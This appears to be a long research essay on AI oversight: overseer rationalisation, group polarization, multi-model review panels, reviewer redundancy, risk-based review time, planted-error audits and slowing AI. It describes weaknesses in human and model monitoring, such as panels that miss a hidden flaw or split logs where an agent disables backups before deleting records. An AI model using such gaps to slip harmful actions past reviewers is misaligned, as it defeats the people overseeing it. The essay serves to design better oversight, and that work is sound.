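Her good impression may be well founded. If she has seen hundreds of similar plans and nearly all were sound, relying on that record is reasonable, and thinking for longer will usually lead her to the right answer. The impression is much less reliable if developers trained the AI on human approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters approved more wrong answers after the AI was trained this way, so an AI's mistakes may also look good at first sight. An overseer who then spends longer finding reasons to agree will become more confident in the wrong plans.

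She is also more likely to rationalise if she has already told colleagues that the plan looks fine. A personal stake, such as having persuaded her employer to buy the system, may have a similar effect, but this is less certain because Kahan's findings are disputed.

None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI, and the shifts from thought alone were modest. The results are a weak reason to deny the overseer her ten minutes, but they suggest that how she uses the time matters. She could first write down what would make the deletion unsafe, such as a backup that does not work. Then she could try to restore a few records from the backup, which might show that her first impression was wrong.

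## When does longer discussion push a group to extremes?

An organisation worried that a single overseer might talk herself into a bad plan could give the decision to a panel. Her colleagues might notice what she missed, but they might also give her new reasons for what she already believed. Psychologists call it group polarization when a group's view after discussion is more extreme than its members' average view before it, in the direction they already leaned.

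Suppose five people rate an AI agent's request from 0 (certainly refuse) to 10 (certainly approve), with 5 as neutral. Their private ratings are 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, which average 6.8. After they talk, their new ratings are 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, which average 8, so the group has polarized towards approval. If the average had moved from 3.2 to 2, the group would have polarized towards refusal.

According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, a group with a median of six on a scale from zero to eight usually ends at seven after discussion, and a group with a median of three usually ends at two. US federal judges are also highly susceptible to this shift, so expertise and a duty to be neutral seem to offer little protection. However, one point on an eight-point scale is a large shift, and several of the experiments below found much smaller shifts or none.

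### From the risky shift to a "law"

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave management students a set of written dilemmas. In one, an engineer must choose between a secure job and a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. The students chose the lowest chance of the company succeeding at which they would advise him to move, first alone and then in groups that had to agree. On average, the groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone. Psychologists called this effect the "risky shift", and it surprised many people, who had expected committees to be cautious.

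The name "risky shift" was too narrow, because on some dilemmas groups became more cautious. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to discuss President de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and Americans, whom they mostly disliked. Discussion made the students like de Gaulle more and Americans less. A year later David Myers and George Bishop grouped American high-school students by their racial attitudes, and discussion widened the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups.

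The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought these results to a wider audience in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He argued that deliberation tends to move groups towards a more extreme position in the direction their members already leaned. People who oppose the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Sunstein called this a "striking empirical regularity", and experiments since then have mostly tested how consistently it occurs.

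### Why discussion moves a group

One explanation is that the group has more arguments for the side it already favours. For example, there might be six good reasons to approve a request and two to refuse it. Each panel member knows three reasons to approve and one to refuse, but different members know different ones. Once they have shared everything, each member knows all eight. The balance in favour of approval has grown from two reasons to four, although nobody has exaggerated or put pressure on anyone.

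The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the group. A member who thinks she is unusually careful may discover that her colleagues are just as careful, and then take a more cautious position to stay ahead of them. People may also adopt whatever view seems to win approval. Either could happen even if members learned each other's ratings but heard no arguments.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined 33 tests of these explanations and found support for both. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the tests of arguments and 0.44 in the tests of comparison. Arguments therefore seem to matter more, but experimenters may have found stronger ways to vary the arguments people heard than to vary how people compared themselves with others. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* goes further and maintains that arguments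 alone can explain polarization and that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Evenly divided groups can help distinguish the explanations. If members shift because they compare themselves with others, the two sides should move further apart. If they shift because of the arguments they hear, the sides should move closer together, since each hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with such groups, involving 455 undergraduates. The two sides moved much closer together, though the researchers also found a smaller shift of the usual polarizing kind. The results are encouraging for a panel whose members start out disagreeing.

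### Like-minded citizens and mock juries

In the best-known demonstration outside the laboratory, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Ten groups, usually of six people from the same city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after spending about fifteen minutes on each issue trying to agree on an answer.

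The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. The final answers were anonymous, so the shift was probably more than a show of loyalty to the group. But the study included only ten groups. All of them were like-minded, so it doesn't show how much mixed groups would have moved.

A much larger experiment shows that the direction of a shift can depend on the question. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members, deciding how severely to punish a defendant. When jurors used a rating scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization predicts. When they set a dollar amount, juries systematically awarded more than their median member had wanted before discussion. Discussion also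 made the awards less predictable.

The researchers suggest that it is easier to argue for a higher monetary award than for a lower one. A panel deciding how much an AI agent may spend might similarly drift in whichever direction is easier to defend, regardless of where its members started.

### What happens in Deliberative Polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling to give citizens better conditions for discussing policy. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials, and assign them at random to small groups. Moderated discussions alternate with sessions in which experts answer questions. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, and moderators discourage shows of hands. Everyone fills in an anonymous questionnaire before and after the discussions.

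The results look very different from those in Colorado. Across 21 of these polls, held mostly in the United States and Britain, 372 small groups discussed a total of 139 policy issues. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 cases, and the group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of them. The average movement was towards the middle, by the equivalent of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

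Individual participants did change their opinions, by an average of two points on the same scale. Many of these changes cancelled out within a group, and the rest did not consistently move the group towards an extreme. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. Groups also did not generally move towards the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

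In America in One Room, a 2019 poll of this kind, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the questions without joining the discussions. Fishkin and his colleagues reported that the Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and felt more warmly towards each other.

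That result concerns the distance between parties, which can shrink even in a group that polarizes. If three members of a panel initially rate their willingness to approve a request at 8 and two rate theirs at 3, the average is 6. If all five end at 7, they agree completely, but the average is more extreme. An organisation that measured only agreement would see an improvement and might miss that the panel had become more willing to approve the request.

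A shift in opinion in either direction is also weak evidence of whether people were right to change their minds. *Beyond Polarization (2026)* links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization can miss the resulting patterns.

Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize and attributed this to their distinctive setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue. But Fishkin's polls also differ from the Colorado groups in other ways. They mix people with different views, employ moderators and do not ask anyone to agree, so it is unclear which of these features a panel would need in order to avoid polarization.

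### Like-minded groups with rules and a moderator

*Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2014 Finnish experiment that separated some of these conditions. The researchers asked 187 Finnish speakers, in like-minded groups, to discuss the status of Swedish, Finland's minority national language. They randomly assigned people to discuss freely or to follow rules that required them to listen, respect others, give reasons and stay open to other views. A moderator enforced the rules and made sure everyone could speak in the groups that had them, but only watched the free groups.

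All participants received the same neutral briefing and talked for two hours. The table shows how their opinions changed on a scale from 0 to 14, where higher numbers are more favourable to Swedish.

| Starting view | Average before | Change after free discussion | Change with rules and a moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of Swedish | 4.15 | −0.25 | +0.32 |
| Favourable to Swedish | about 10.2 | +0.37 | −0.03 |

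Both sides became more extreme after free discussion. In groups with rules and a moderator, the critics became more moderate and the supporters hardly moved. Overall, opinions moved 0.31 points towards the extremes in the free-discussion groups and 0.16 points away from them in the moderated groups.

These shifts are only about 2% and 1% of the scale. The statistical tests also treated each participant as a separate observation, although people in the same group had heard the same conversation, which makes the difference look more certain than it was. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions? (2019)* reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

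An earlier Finnish experiment, in 2012, is often taken as evidence that moderated groups do not polarize even when everyone agrees. It assigned 207 people to like-minded or evenly mixed groups to discuss immigration for a little over three hours. Every group had a moderator, rules and a balanced briefing. On a 14-point scale, opponents of immigration became 0.67 points more favourable to it in like-minded groups and 1.8 points more favourable in mixed ones. Supporters became slightly more favourable in like-minded groups and hardly changed in mixed ones.

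These results are less reassuring when compared with the control group, which only filled in the questionnaires. Opponents in the control group became 0.49 points more favourable, nearly as much as opponents in like-minded groups. Supporters in the control group became 0.51 points less favourable, while supporters in like-minded groups became more favourable. So relative to the control group, like-minded supporters did polarize, by more than half a point.

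Only the supporters who had learned no new facts about immigration became more extreme. The researchers did not control who learned new facts, so this result cannot show that learning prevents polarization. But it fits the idea that groups become more extreme when their members share opinions without adding information.

### Which conditions make the difference

The next table sets these discussions side by side.

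| Discussion | Length | Members' views | Rules and active moderator | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 15 minutes an issue | Like-minded | No | More extreme |
| Finland 2014, free groups | 2 hours | Like-minded | No | Slightly more extreme |
| Finland 2014, moderated groups | 2 hours | Like-minded | Yes | Slightly less extreme |
| Finland 2012, like-minded groups | Over 3 hours | Like-minded | Yes | Opponents less extreme, supporters slightly more |
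| Deliberative Polls | Typically a weekend | Mixed | Yes | Slightly less extreme |

Including a mix of views is the best-supported way to keep discussion from pushing a group to extremes. The 455 students converged strongly in evenly divided groups, and in 2012 the opponents of immigration moved much further when half their group disagreed with them. But supporters in those mixed groups stayed where they were, so a mix of views does not pull everyone towards the middle. People may move only when they hear something they find convincing.

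Rules and a moderator probably help too, since the 2014 experiment assigned them at random. It tested them together, so it doesn't show whether the rules would have worked without a person to enforce them. A balanced briefing is not enough on its own, because the groups that discussed freely in that experiment had one and still polarized.

Private voting is not enough to keep a group from extremes either. Participants in Colorado and the Finns in free groups gave their final opinions anonymously. Public votes may do extra harm, because a show of hands lets everyone see which side is winning before the arguments are finished, and members of a group that must agree have a reason to join that side. None of these experiments compared public and private voting directly.

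### Whether the length of a discussion matters

In the table, Colorado's groups became more extreme in fifteen minutes, while groups in a Deliberative Poll became slightly more moderate over a weekend. The longer discussion could explain the difference, but so could the poll's experts, its moderators or the presence of people who disagreed. The 2014 experiment is more informative because both kinds of group talked for two hours and moved in opposite directions, so two hours of discussion evidently has no fixed effect.

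The two explanations of polarization imply different timing. If shared arguments cause the shift, it should slow down as people run out of new ones. In the example with eight reasons, a panel that has heard all eight can talk for another hour without learning anything. If comparison causes the shift, most of it could happen within minutes, as soon as everyone knows where the others stand. Neither explanation gives much reason to think a third hour would be worse than a second.

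Repetition could prolong the shift. As the last section described, silent repetition may make one person's opinion more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) tested whether speaking has the same effect by varying how often each group member talked about an issue and heard the others talk about it. People who expressed their views repeatedly became more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them as their own.

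This is the closest evidence we have on the effect of length, and it is limited. Brauer and colleagues varied the number of times people spoke rather than the number of minutes, and a long meeting need not be repetitive. Most other research compares discussion with no discussion. An experiment that randomly gave similar groups either twenty minutes or two hours, with the same briefing and moderator, would be much more informative, but there seem to be almost no such experiments.

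Opinions can also keep changing after a meeting ends. In the 2012 Finnish experiment, opponents of immigration in like-minded groups continued to become more favourable to it over the next three weeks, and their total change grew from 0.67 to 1.1 points. Measuring opinions only at the end of a discussion may therefore overstate or understate its effect.

### When language models discuss

Organisations can also ask several AI models to discuss a decision, which is quicker than gathering people, but these groups do not reliably behave like human ones. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on moral dilemmas in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. Each model rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself that talked for six rounds.

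In groups, the models rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of others, such as by pushing someone to his death to save five. The odds of a higher rating on these dilemmas were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was less direct, as in flipping a switch.

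A shift towards accepting harm is not necessarily group polarization. A model that rates an action 3 out of 7 alone and 4 in a group has moved to the middle of the scale, not towards an extreme. This looks more like what happened with the juries' dollar awards, which discussion pushed in one direction regardless of the starting point. The shift matters for oversight because a developer who tests a model only on its own could underestimate what several copies would approve together.

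Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, simulated group discussions with language models to study group polarization. They added a one-sentence rule of behaviour to every agent's instructions and compared the results with matching runs that lacked the rule. Some rules produced more discussion without making the groups' opinions more extreme, so more discussion among models does not necessarily increase polarization.

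*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks? (2026)* reviews other simulations in which echo chambers and human-like polarization emerged among models that interact through a network. It also describes debates in which models converged because they accepted and rejected each other's claims unevenly. Its authors knew of no study in this line of work that had measured both polarization and how well the group performed its task. Without both measurements, it is hard to tell whether models whose views shift together are correcting each other's mistakes or spreading them.

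Too much agreement may be the greater danger. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives (2026)* examines a model that consults others before deciding, and warns that a flawed consensus can override the model's correct knowledge. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task (2026)* reports a related problem in its title, which is a reason not to use simulated panels to predict how human panels would decide.

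*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld (2026)* proposes that discussion can fail when models disagree privately but side with the majority in public. A model that does this may later adopt the public answer as its own. It also deprives the other models of a chance to correct themselves, since visible disagreement prompts them to reconsider. The more often models withhold disagreement, the less discussion adds to a majority vote over their independent answers.

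Suppose three models review an agent's plan to delete old records. Two overlook that the backup is empty, and the third notices but goes along with them. The log would show unanimous approval after six rounds of discussion, and a human reading it would see no sign of a problem. An organisation could reduce this risk by recording each model's answer before it sees the others' and sending every case with a dissenting first answer to a person.

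### A panel that must approve an AI's action

How polarization affects a human panel's decision depends on where its members start and how sure they must be to approve a request. In the earlier example, five people's average rating rose from 6.8 to 8. If the organisation approves any request that scores above 5, the panel would have approved this one without the discussion. Polarization moves a group further from the neutral point, so it cannot alone move the group across that point.

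A stricter approval rule is more vulnerable to polarization. If the organisation requires an average of at least 7.5, the request fails before the discussion but passes after it. The panel that fell from 3.2 to 2 refuses under either rule. When approval requires strong confidence, polarization can therefore add approvals but never refusals, even though the strict rule is meant to make approval harder. If the organisation instead blocks a request only when the panel is strongly against it, polarization can add only refusals.

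Some of the extra approvals are correct, since most requests are harmless. But overseers also lean toward approving harmful requests that look safe at first, and a discussion that only strengthens first impressions will lead them to approve those too.

The organisation could start by asking each member for a private rating and the main reason for it. If all five lean towards approval, the panel is like-minded on this decision, even if its members come from different departments and vote for different parties. The organisation could then add a reviewer who leans towards refusal, if it can find one. Appointing a member to argue for refusal is a weaker substitute, since she may not believe the case or know the best arguments for it.

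*The Empty Chair (2025)* explores using language models to raise perspectives that are missing from a policy discussion. A model could do the same for a like-minded review panel by presenting the case for refusal. It would be more useful if it differed from the agent under review, because a copy might overlook the same fault. For the same reason, the panel's briefing should not consist only of the agent's account of its plan.

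A moderator could ask for evidence against the plan before anyone says how they would vote, call on members who have not spoken, and watch for repetition. Once people are restating each other's points, another half hour is unlikely to bring out many new ones, and the experiments on repeated expression suggest that the repetition may harden opinions. The panel would use that time better by testing the plan, or by adjourning until somebody has tested it.

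There is little research on discussion length, so an organisation that runs many panels should test its effects. It could randomly give some panels fifteen minutes and others an hour, and compare them using the before-and-after check suggested earlier for single reviewers.

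## Is it better to give one overseer more time or to add overseers?

An organisation with twenty minutes to review a request can give all twenty to one person, or give two people ten minutes each. If the two people discuss the request, their views may shift, as they did in the groups described above. So suppose they judge separately and the organisation averages their answers. The better choice then depends on where the reviewers' errors come from.

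### The arithmetic of second opinions

The earlier formula for averaged judgements separated reviewers' shared bias from their noise, and that noise has two sources. People differ from each other, because one reviewer is always a little stricter than the next. And the same person gives different answers to the same case on different days. Let B be the shared bias, P the variance between people and W the variance within one person. If n people each make k independent attempts to estimate, for example, how likely an action is to do harm, the average of all their estimates has an expected squared error of

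B² + P/n + W/(nk).

If we treat giving one overseer more time as giving her more attempts, it increases k, which shrinks only the last term. Adding overseers increases n, which shrinks the last two terms. Neither reduces B. The table shows the result when B² is 1 and P and W are both 4.

| Who judges | Shared bias | Between people | Within a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
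| One person, twice | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| One person, without limit | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Two people, once each | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

With these numbers, a single attempt by a second person helps as much as unlimited further attempts by the first. In general, unlimited attempts by one person are as good as one attempt each by 1 + W/P people. If every attempt takes the same resources, asking someone new is always better than asking the same person again.

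### What a person's second guess is worth

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses had a squared error 8% lower than that of the first guess when people guessed again immediately, and 18% lower when they guessed again three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014) and found that averaging helped in both conditions.

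*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used a much larger data set, about 1.2 million guesses from three yearly contests in Dutch casinos. Visitors competed for €100,000 by guessing how many objects were in a giant transparent champagne glass. Many entered more than once, which made it possible to compare repeated guesses by one person with guesses by different people. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but averaging even ten of them was less accurate, on average, than averaging one guess each from two people.

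By extrapolation, unlimited guesses from one person were worth as much as single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that gain came from people improving at the task. Without that improvement, the figure was about 1.5, so P was about twice W.

Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, found an even smaller benefit when they asked students in Zurich for five guesses in a row about Swiss statistics. On average, unlimited guesses from one person would be worth about as much as single guesses from 1.3 other people. The figure ranged from 2.7 people on one question to 0.9 on another, where repeated guessing was worse than asking one other person once. Rauhut and Lorenz suspect that some students convinced themselves that their first guess was right, while others made increasingly wild guesses.

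The casino contest also shows how large a shared bias can be. Even with the type of average that best suited these guesses, the combined estimates of more than 150,000 people were 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015, and adding thousands more guessers would not have helped.

### Breaks and sleeping on a problem

People often hope that a problem will look clearer after a break, which psychologists call incubation. In the casino data, averaging two guesses made at the same moment reduced the squared error by 16–18%, compared with about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart, probably because people forget their first guess and so repeat fewer of its errors. But the benefit of waiting is uncertain, because participants chose when to guess again and Steegen and colleagues did not find that a delay made the second guess more useful.

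One night may be too short a wait between guesses. Some of the similarity between a person's guesses fades with time, and van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that this part halves about every eight days, so only about 8% of it would disappear overnight. Even with unlimited waiting between guesses, one person's guesses were worth slightly less than guesses from two people.

A break has the advantage of using no reviewing time, since the reviewer can work on other requests before returning to the first one. An auditor could easily wait three weeks before looking at a case again, but that wouldn't work for an agent that needs an answer today. When time is short, several quick attempts may be better. Five casino guesses made within about half a day of each other were roughly as accurate as two made more than six days apart.

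These studies measured guesses about quantities, so they do not show whether a night's sleep helps a reviewer who is tired or stuck on a hard technical problem. The earlier experiments on choosing a car found no benefit from three minutes of distraction, but that is a much shorter break.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula treats extra time as repeated attempts with the same evidence, but extra time is more valuable when it is used to gather new evidence. A patent examiner who spends an extra hour searching more databases can find evidence that corrects a bias all her colleagues share. One person with time to test a backup may therefore be a better safeguard than five who only read the agent's summary.

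It also assumes that, apart from the shared bias, people's errors are independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 4%. But if one harmful request in ten looks so harmless that everybody approves it, and each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest, both will miss about 11%. A third reviewer would reduce this only to about 10%.

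Shared training can give overseers the same blind spots. Ghanem (2026) describes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs often failed on the same inputs. Researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents. In one of the new studies, a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

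A variety of reviewers can still catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which usually also rise when an organisation acts on any reviewer's objection.

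Reviewers also influence each other. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for a rare letter E. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from combining the results of two people working alone. In a second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent less time searching. These pairs still found more targets than one person did, but they also spent more time in total. Cymek did not test one person given twice as much time.

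Adding a second person to watch an automated system may achieve less than giving one person more time. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people monitored an automated system in a simulated chemical plant. Pairs did not check a significantly larger share of the system's decisions than people working alone, apparently because each person relied on the other.

Hospitals have a similar problem when two nurses check a drug dose. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. The nurses nearly always double-checked when required, but only about 1% of their checks were fully independent, according to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. In most of the others, the second nurse had some idea of what the first had found. These checks did not significantly reduce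 errors, although a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

Seeing other people's answers can improve each person's answer but make the group's average worse. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) found this on a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who viewed more public information made better forecasts but gave less weight to what they alone knew, so the average forecast became worse.

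Finally, some problems can only be caught by one person who reviews the whole log. For example, an agent might switch off the backups in step 3 and delete the original records in step 40. If two reviewers each read half the log, both could find nothing wrong, while one person who read all of it might connect the two steps.

Having two people read everything solves this, but both must spend time understanding the case. If that takes 40 minutes and each judgement then takes ten, two hours are enough for one person to judge the case eight times or for two people to judge it twice each. With the values in the table, the expected squared error is 5.5 for one person and 4 for two, so using two people is still better. But if understanding the case takes 100 minutes, two people with an hour each would run out of time before judging it, so it is better to give one person both hours.

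### When one more minute is worth its cost

Most organisations have a fixed number of hours and many cases to review. Giving every case the same time is simple but wasteful, because a minute of review prevents more harm in some cases than in others.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a case contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Let q be the chance that the case contains an error, and L the extra cost of missing the error rather than catching it, measured in minutes of work. After V minutes, checking for one more minute saves about

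(qL/κ)e^(−V/κ) minutes.

The reviewer should stop when this falls to one, which happens after κ ln(qL/κ) minutes. If qL is less than κ, she should not check the case at all. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, and fixing it takes ten minutes if it is caught and ten hours if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of cases contain an error.

The next table applies this to three equally common kinds of request. As in the earlier example, 2% of each kind are harmful, and the times to find and fix an error are Lijo's.

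| Cost of a missed error | Equal time | Chance of missing it | Time set by stakes | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.7 minutes | 26% | none | 100% |
| 10 hours | 6.7 minutes | 26% | 4.3 minutes | 42% |
| 100 hours | 6.7 minutes | 26% | 15.9 minutes | 4% |

Both plans use about 20 minutes of review time for every three requests, one of each kind. When every request gets equal time, an average of 35 minutes is lost to missed errors per three requests. Setting review time by the stakes reduces this loss to 11 minutes, even though reviewers miss more of the low-stakes errors.

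Reversibility matters because mistakes that can be undone do less harm. Ghanem calls it the most important criterion for deciding which actions need a person's approval. The others are how severe the harm would be, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the request. If an agent waits during the review, the organisation should include the cost of that wait in the cost of each minute of review.

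The search model often overstates the value of more time because, in the model, a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, even if the crucial step is missing from the log. The model also treats all reviewers as the same, so two people searching for five minutes each would find as much as one searching for ten. The reason to add a second person is therefore to find errors that the first never would.

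### Sorting cases by risk

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that giving some cases more attention than others can work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial, an AI system chose whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in this group and 73.8% in the other, with the same rate of false alarms. About 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single reader, which reduced the reading work by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

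The trial shows that two readers for every case were unnecessary once radiologists had the AI's help. Because the AI pointed out suspicious areas as well as sorting cases, the trial does not show how much the sorting alone contributed.

If a system chooses which cases people review, they may never see the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it was able to detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it when they also did ordinary reviews, which included unflagged cases. An organisation that lets low-risk requests through should therefore review a random sample of them.

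Reviewers can also misjudge how much checking a case needs. Lijo had an AI model check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model let no errors through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a mistake. Warning the model that the 3% rate was unverified barely helped. This was one AI model following explicit instructions about costs, and people may behave differently. Still, an organisation should measure an agent's error rate before telling reviewers how reliable it is. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% in Lijo's example, the organisation would need to check 352 cases thoroughly and find no errors.

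### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may repeat its mistakes, just as a second nurse may repeat the first one's. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The organisation can then see how often reviewers disagreed with the AI and how often they changed their minds. If they never disagree with an AI that is known to make mistakes, they are probably not checking it.

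In the prediction experiments described earlier, hiding the AI's answer altogether protected people from its mistakes but also kept them from using its correct answers. Recording a judgement before looking at the AI's answer could preserve both benefits, though it takes longer.

Another option is to keep the two judgements separate and give disagreements to a third party. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone.

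When an agent asks to delete records, the reviewer could first look at the proposed command and the state of the backup. She would write down whether she would allow the deletion before reading the agent's reasons for it.

### Planting known errors

Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, partly because people often miss things they rarely see. Planting errors also lets an organisation estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they catch nine real errors in the same period, there were probably about 15, so they missed about six.

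Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for that catch rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors could easily be from 11 to 25. The organisation must also make sure that a planted request cannot do any harm if someone approves it.

The planted errors need to resemble the real ones in both subtlety and kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every AI reviewer it tested caught more errors when they were blatant than when they were subtle. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker caught 67% of planted mistakes in mathematics but only 54% of those in cross-references.

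Ghanem suggests testing whether planted errors resemble the AI's own by comparing how often reviewers miss each kind. An organisation can find the AI's own errors by auditing a sample of its work very thoroughly. If reviewers miss 40% of those but only 20% of the planted ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot or the reviewers share some of the AI's blind spots.

An organisation can test whether its own reviewers need more time or more colleagues by planting realistic errors in the requests they review. It could randomly assign some requests to one reviewer for twenty minutes and others to two reviewers who work separately for ten minutes each. If the pairs catch more planted errors without rejecting many more good requests, the organisation should add reviewers. If the single reviewers do better, reviewers probably need most of ten minutes just to understand a request.

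## What would slowing the AI to a human pace achieve?

Adding reviewers or rationing their time doesn't slow the AI itself. People who want to slow AI down have proposed three ways to do it, and each would give different people more time to think.

| Proposal | What has to wait | Who gains time | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model more slowly | Every step the model takes | People watching it work | Seconds a step |
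| Hold consequential actions | Chosen actions, such as payments | The people who must approve them | Minutes to days |
| Delay the next model | Training, release or use of a new model | Evaluators, safety researchers and governments | Weeks to years |

### Running the model more slowly

In 2024 Lester Leong proposed running advanced AI on "slow substrates", meaning hardware that can never exceed a low speed, such as computers that calculate with DNA or chemical reactions. People could then follow a very capable system's work as it happened and step in if something went wrong. He based the idea on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that think better, minds that think faster and minds that work together in large numbers, and put it as a formula:

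total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents.

If the formula is right, a developer can make an AI no more powerful overall than the people overseeing it by cutting its speed, without reducing the quality of its thinking. But by the same formula, an organisation that slows each agent twentyfold and then runs twenty times as many loses the benefit, and its reviewers still face 600 requests an hour.

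Ordinary computers can also run a model slowly. Mercury 2 would write at a person's reading speed if it produced about five tokens a second instead of 939. Exotic hardware would only make the speed limit harder to remove. Leong also expected that developers might have to train the AI on fast machines before moving it to slow ones, in which case a fast copy would exist before the slow one. He did not think slow hardware alone could control a superintelligent system, which might eventually get onto faster machines.

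Slowing a model helps most when someone is watching it live, because it leaves more time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible damage. But it slows only the model's own thinking. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes a million records. At a twentieth of its normal speed, the agent might take ten minutes to write the script instead of thirty seconds, but the script would still run at full speed.

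Slowing every step also uses most of the extra time on harmless ones. If an agent's job has 600 one-second steps, three of which could do serious harm, stretching every step to twenty seconds adds more than three hours and gives the overseer twenty seconds for each dangerous step. Delaying only the three dangerous steps, by twenty minutes each, adds one hour and gives her sixty times as long to consider each one. But someone must know in advance which steps are dangerous, and some steps do harm only in combination. An overseer who follows the whole job at reading speed is more likely to spot those combinations.

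### A slow player against a fast one

Leong tested part of his idea with StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build bases and armies in real time. He used GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old at the time. Software described the state of the game to the model in words, and the model replied with an analysis and a list of orders. Each reply took about six seconds, and Leong added further delays. The opponent was the weakest of the game's built-in computer players, which follow fixed rules.

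| Added delay | Time per answer | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 25 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 31 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 37 seconds | 0 |

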